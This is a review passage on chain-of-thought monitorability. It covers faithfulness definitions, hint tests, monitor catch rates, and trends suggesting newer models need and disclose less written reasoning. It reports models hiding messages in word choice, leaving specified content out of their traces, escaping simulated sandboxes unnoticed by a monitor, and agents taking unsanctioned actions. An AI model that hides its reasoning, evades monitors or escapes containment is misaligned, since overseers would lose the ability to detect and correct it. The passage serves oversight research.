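Hidden messages are a more extreme case of influence without disclosure. A model could encode information in its word choice and depend on it completely, while an ordinary reader saw only routine reasoning. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) describe three ways a trace can be unfaithful and recommend different tests for each: paraphrasing tests for hidden messages, hint tests for post-hoc rationalisation, and trace edits for text that supports the model's computation without describing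 it. They conclude that developers should report a set of tests instead of one faithfulness score.

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that reasoning traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret models. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes have serious consequences, with 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

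Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes. Requiring sound reasoning goes beyond Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which flawed reasoning can still be faithful. But Barez and colleagues do not require a trace to match the internal computation step by step.

Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model adds up the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely hints that the sum is 32. The model may copy 32 into its last step without saying where it came from. They recommend checking traces with causal methods such as activation patching. Patching could show that the written 32 determined the answer, but the trace would still not mention the hint. Causal tests therefore address only part of their complaint, and the rest requires changing the question and reading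 what the model writes.

### Incomplete traces that still help a monitor

Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete but still consider them a valuable extra layer of safety. A monitor can catch cheating from a single sentence that reveals the intention to cheat. METR's monitor caught nearly all uses of a clue, even though in many traces the model never acknowledged it.

An incomplete trace cannot give much reassurance. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and states its intention in 40% of those. A monitor flags every run with such a statement, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of honest runs. A flagged run then has about an 80% chance of being misbehaviour. An unflagged run still has about a 0.6% chance, compared with 1% before anyone read the trace.

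Barez et al. and Korbak et al. disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez et al. mainly object to treating a trace as a sufficient explanation of a decision. Korbak et al. recommend monitoring only in addition to other safety research, and warn that a benign-looking trace can create a false sense of safety. They also call monitorability fragile, because traces could become less informative if training rewards short or acceptable-looking reasoning, or if new network designs let models reason at length without writing.

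Whether a monitor is good enough also depends on what happens after it flags something. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the developer can have the model try again with little effort. The same monitor might be useless if each alarm required a day of expert review.

### Tasks that require visible reasoning

Written reasoning is most likely to be useful to a monitor when the model cannot do the task without writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier paper by Emmons and others. According to its summary of that paper, the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks, so models have to reveal their reasoning.

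The evaluation includes only correct answers to questions that are hard for models. A judge model rates each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer). On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, ARC AGI and the AIME mathematics competition, five reasoning models from 2025 averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. In a check, removing an important step from traces lowered their coverage scores, and scrambling the language lowered their legibility scores.

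These ratings are evidence of coherence. The ticket trace would get full marks on both scales whether or not the model relied on it, because coverage measures whether the text contains what a reader needs, not whether it matches what the network did. Passages that contradict the answer don't lower the coverage score either, as long as the necessary reasoning is there. Emmons and colleagues describe the ratings as a measure of how monitorable models are by default, not of how they behave when trying to evade a monitor.

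The further conclusion that the text shows the reasoning behind the answer depends on the questions being too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning. That assumption can go out of date. The AIME allows students an average of 12 minutes per problem, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without written working. A developer who repeated the ratings today would need to test the same model on the same questions without written reasoning and keep only the questions it failed.

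When a model fails a task without a written trace, this shows only that the tester did not get it to succeed. More attempts, a better prompt or some meaningless extra tokens might have worked. If the model really cannot do the task without writing, the text must contain information it uses, but not necessarily the information a monitor wants. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Planning an attack over several days probably does, but approving a dangerous request might take no more reasoning than refusing it.

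### Measuring detection directly

Researchers can measure monitorability by giving traces to a monitor and counting what it detects, instead of inferring it from faithfulness. Guan and colleagues proposed this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), they define monitorability by whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the trace, and a trace can pass even if it does not faithfully explain the answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives examples of their three kinds of evaluation, and in each the monitor reads the trace but not the final answer.

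| Evaluation | What the monitor must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input affected the behaviour | Instructions reward the model for deliberately answering wrongly |
| Process | Signs of a valid route to a correct answer | The monitor lists the theorems that the model applied |
| Outcome property | A feature of the behaviour that someone labelled separately | The model claims to have finished a task that lacked necessary information |

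Intervention evaluations resemble hint tests, but they score the monitor's verdicts, including those on answers the hint did not affect. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses this kind of design and shows the monitor only the output from the hinted run. A monitor that reads only text can succeed only if the text contains some evidence of the hint's influence. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also adjusts the monitor's catch rate for answers that matched the cue by chance.

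A monitor can miss evidence even when it has all the information it needs. Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B to look for security flaws in code, then had three OpenAI models judge its analyses. The judges were given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. They put 42% of the analyses in the right category (correct, partially correct or incorrect), while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across analyses by DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the judges identified only 4 of 34 incorrect ones. In one case, all three judges accepted DeepSeek-14B's false claim that null characters inside a string would make the program write past the end of its memory. The functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the first null character, so this could not happen. Two people who labelled DeepSeek-14B's analyses agreed moderately well, so people could do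 the task with some consistency.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues suppressed an internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability. This changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while suppressing random directions changed 5 to 11. They present this result as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, alongside a monitor's failure. The causal evidence is borderline (p = 0.051 for the changed verdicts). The experiment also altered the network instead of the text, so it does not show that the written trace influenced the verdict. The monitor's failure is much clearer, but it would be a detection failure however faithful the traces were.

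Their second experiment had the opposite result. On a small set of questions with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the network found no compact mechanism behind the changes. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the result doesn't show that reading the trace helped. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how well monitors do with actions alone, the trace alone and both together. If adding the trace makes no difference, a high catch rate is not evidence that the trace is informative.

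A reported percentage also needs a clear denominator. 凤凰网 reports an AISI experiment in which a monitor checked models' actions, but not their reasoning, while the models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, and over all runs the rate would be about 16%. The 45% is more useful for judging the monitor, and the 16% for estimating how often the model would escape unnoticed under those conditions. Neither figure measures how many attempts a monitor would have caught by reading the reasoning.

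A catch rate also applies only where the monitor is running. Davies and Bearman describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time.

### Predictions and hidden reasons

Baker and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the study by Guan and colleagues, argued in 2025 that oversight should aim for monitorability instead of faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer monitorability: nobody can yet interpret a network's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly.

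A critic can reply that a trace may let a monitor predict an action while hiding the main reason for it. Suppose a purchasing agent always writes that it chose a supplier because its price was lowest, but it actually favours one supplier regardless of price. A monitor that relies on the written reason will predict every purchase correctly while that supplier is the cheapest, and will be wrong as soon as another offers a lower price. The hidden reason matters because it determines what the agent does in new situations.

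Better tests can answer part of this objection. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* scores the trace for one question by how much reading it improves a second model's prediction of the answer to a related question. For the purchasing agent, such a test could include cases in which another supplier was cheaper. But it could reveal favouritism only if someone suspected it or happened to vary the right detail. Hint tests have the same limitation. Direct measurement is still the best evidence for claims about detection, but success on one kind of behaviour doesn't prove that the trace gives the real reasons in general.

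### Models that need less written reasoning

Recent evidence from developers and governments suggests that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI's November 2026 study examined two indirect measures: how much models can do without a written reasoning trace, and how well they can control what their traces contain. Better pretraining and some changes to network design increased what models could do without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about pretraining and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship between pretraining and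 monitorability for their own models.

AISI's December 2026 findings support the same conclusion. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI did not report how often models do this without being told to.

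Measuring how well a model can control its trace is a poor substitute for measuring what a monitor catches. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what the models had to control and which evaluation the researchers used. A model may also be able to hide its reasoning but never do so.

OpenAI has reported a more direct result for GPT-6 Astra. According to the system card released with the model, as quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This result is relevant to how much a model discloses in its traces, as well as to whether monitors can detect misbehaviour.

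If a model can solve problems without visible reasoning, the trace is not necessary for that model on those problems. This ability does not make traces less coherent and may make them more so, since a model that can already produce the answer can more easily write a tidy argument for it. But agreement becomes weaker evidence that the trace influenced the answer, and an unchanged answer after a trace edit becomes harder to interpret. A pass on a flip-to-target test keeps most of its value, because a model that ignored the edited trace would be unlikely to give the predicted answer.

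Disclosure becomes less certain as more influences can affect a model's behaviour without passing through the text. A monitor may still catch bad behaviour if models keep writing about it when they don't need to. But a catch rate measured when the model had to write out its reasoning may not hold when it no longer has to. It is unclear how much this applies to dangerous behaviour, because the clearest measurements come from mathematics problems. Solving a competition problem internally differs from internally planning a long sequence of actions and reacting to their results.

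### Small open models and closed frontier models

Much of the evidence about influence, including the 77% figure in the worked update, comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Hint tests and direct tests of monitors are easier to run on frontier models, so there is more evidence about disclosure and detection in those models than about influence.

It is risky to assume that the small-model results apply to frontier models. A frontier model can answer more questions directly, which should reduce its need for a trace, but it also attempts longer tasks, where it may need the trace more. Somov and colleagues found changes in both directions as Qwen3 models grew, depending on the task. Frontier models may also be better at detecting planted errors, and their training may differ from that of small models.

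The network design may differ too. According to Davies and Bearman, media reports described GPT-6 Astra as a "looped transformer", which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing each token. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this. If the reports are right, Astra can perform more sequential steps of computation between written tokens than an ordinary transformer of the same depth, which weakens the argument that long reasoning must pass through the text.

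Outsiders often see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, and an agreement check on a summary tests only the summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation, backtracking and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. They looked for five things:

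- access to raw traces and details of the network's design for qualified outsiders
- a rating of how readable the traces are
- results from several kinds of faithfulness test
- the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss
- the improvement in detection from reading the trace

At least one developer had reported each of the five, but none had reported them all. The developers also used different tasks and definitions, so their figures are hard to compare. Google DeepMind, for instance, made separate claims that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models and that its reasoning was still legible and informative.

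METR, an outside evaluator, has already examined raw traces from developers' internal models under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said that it may share such traces for specific purposes. Davies and Bearman recommend extending access to accredited researchers, governments and other qualified evaluators. With raw traces, these evaluators could check coherence and disclosure in the text the model actually wrote. To test influence, they would also need either a way to edit a trace and have the model continue from it, or access to the weights.
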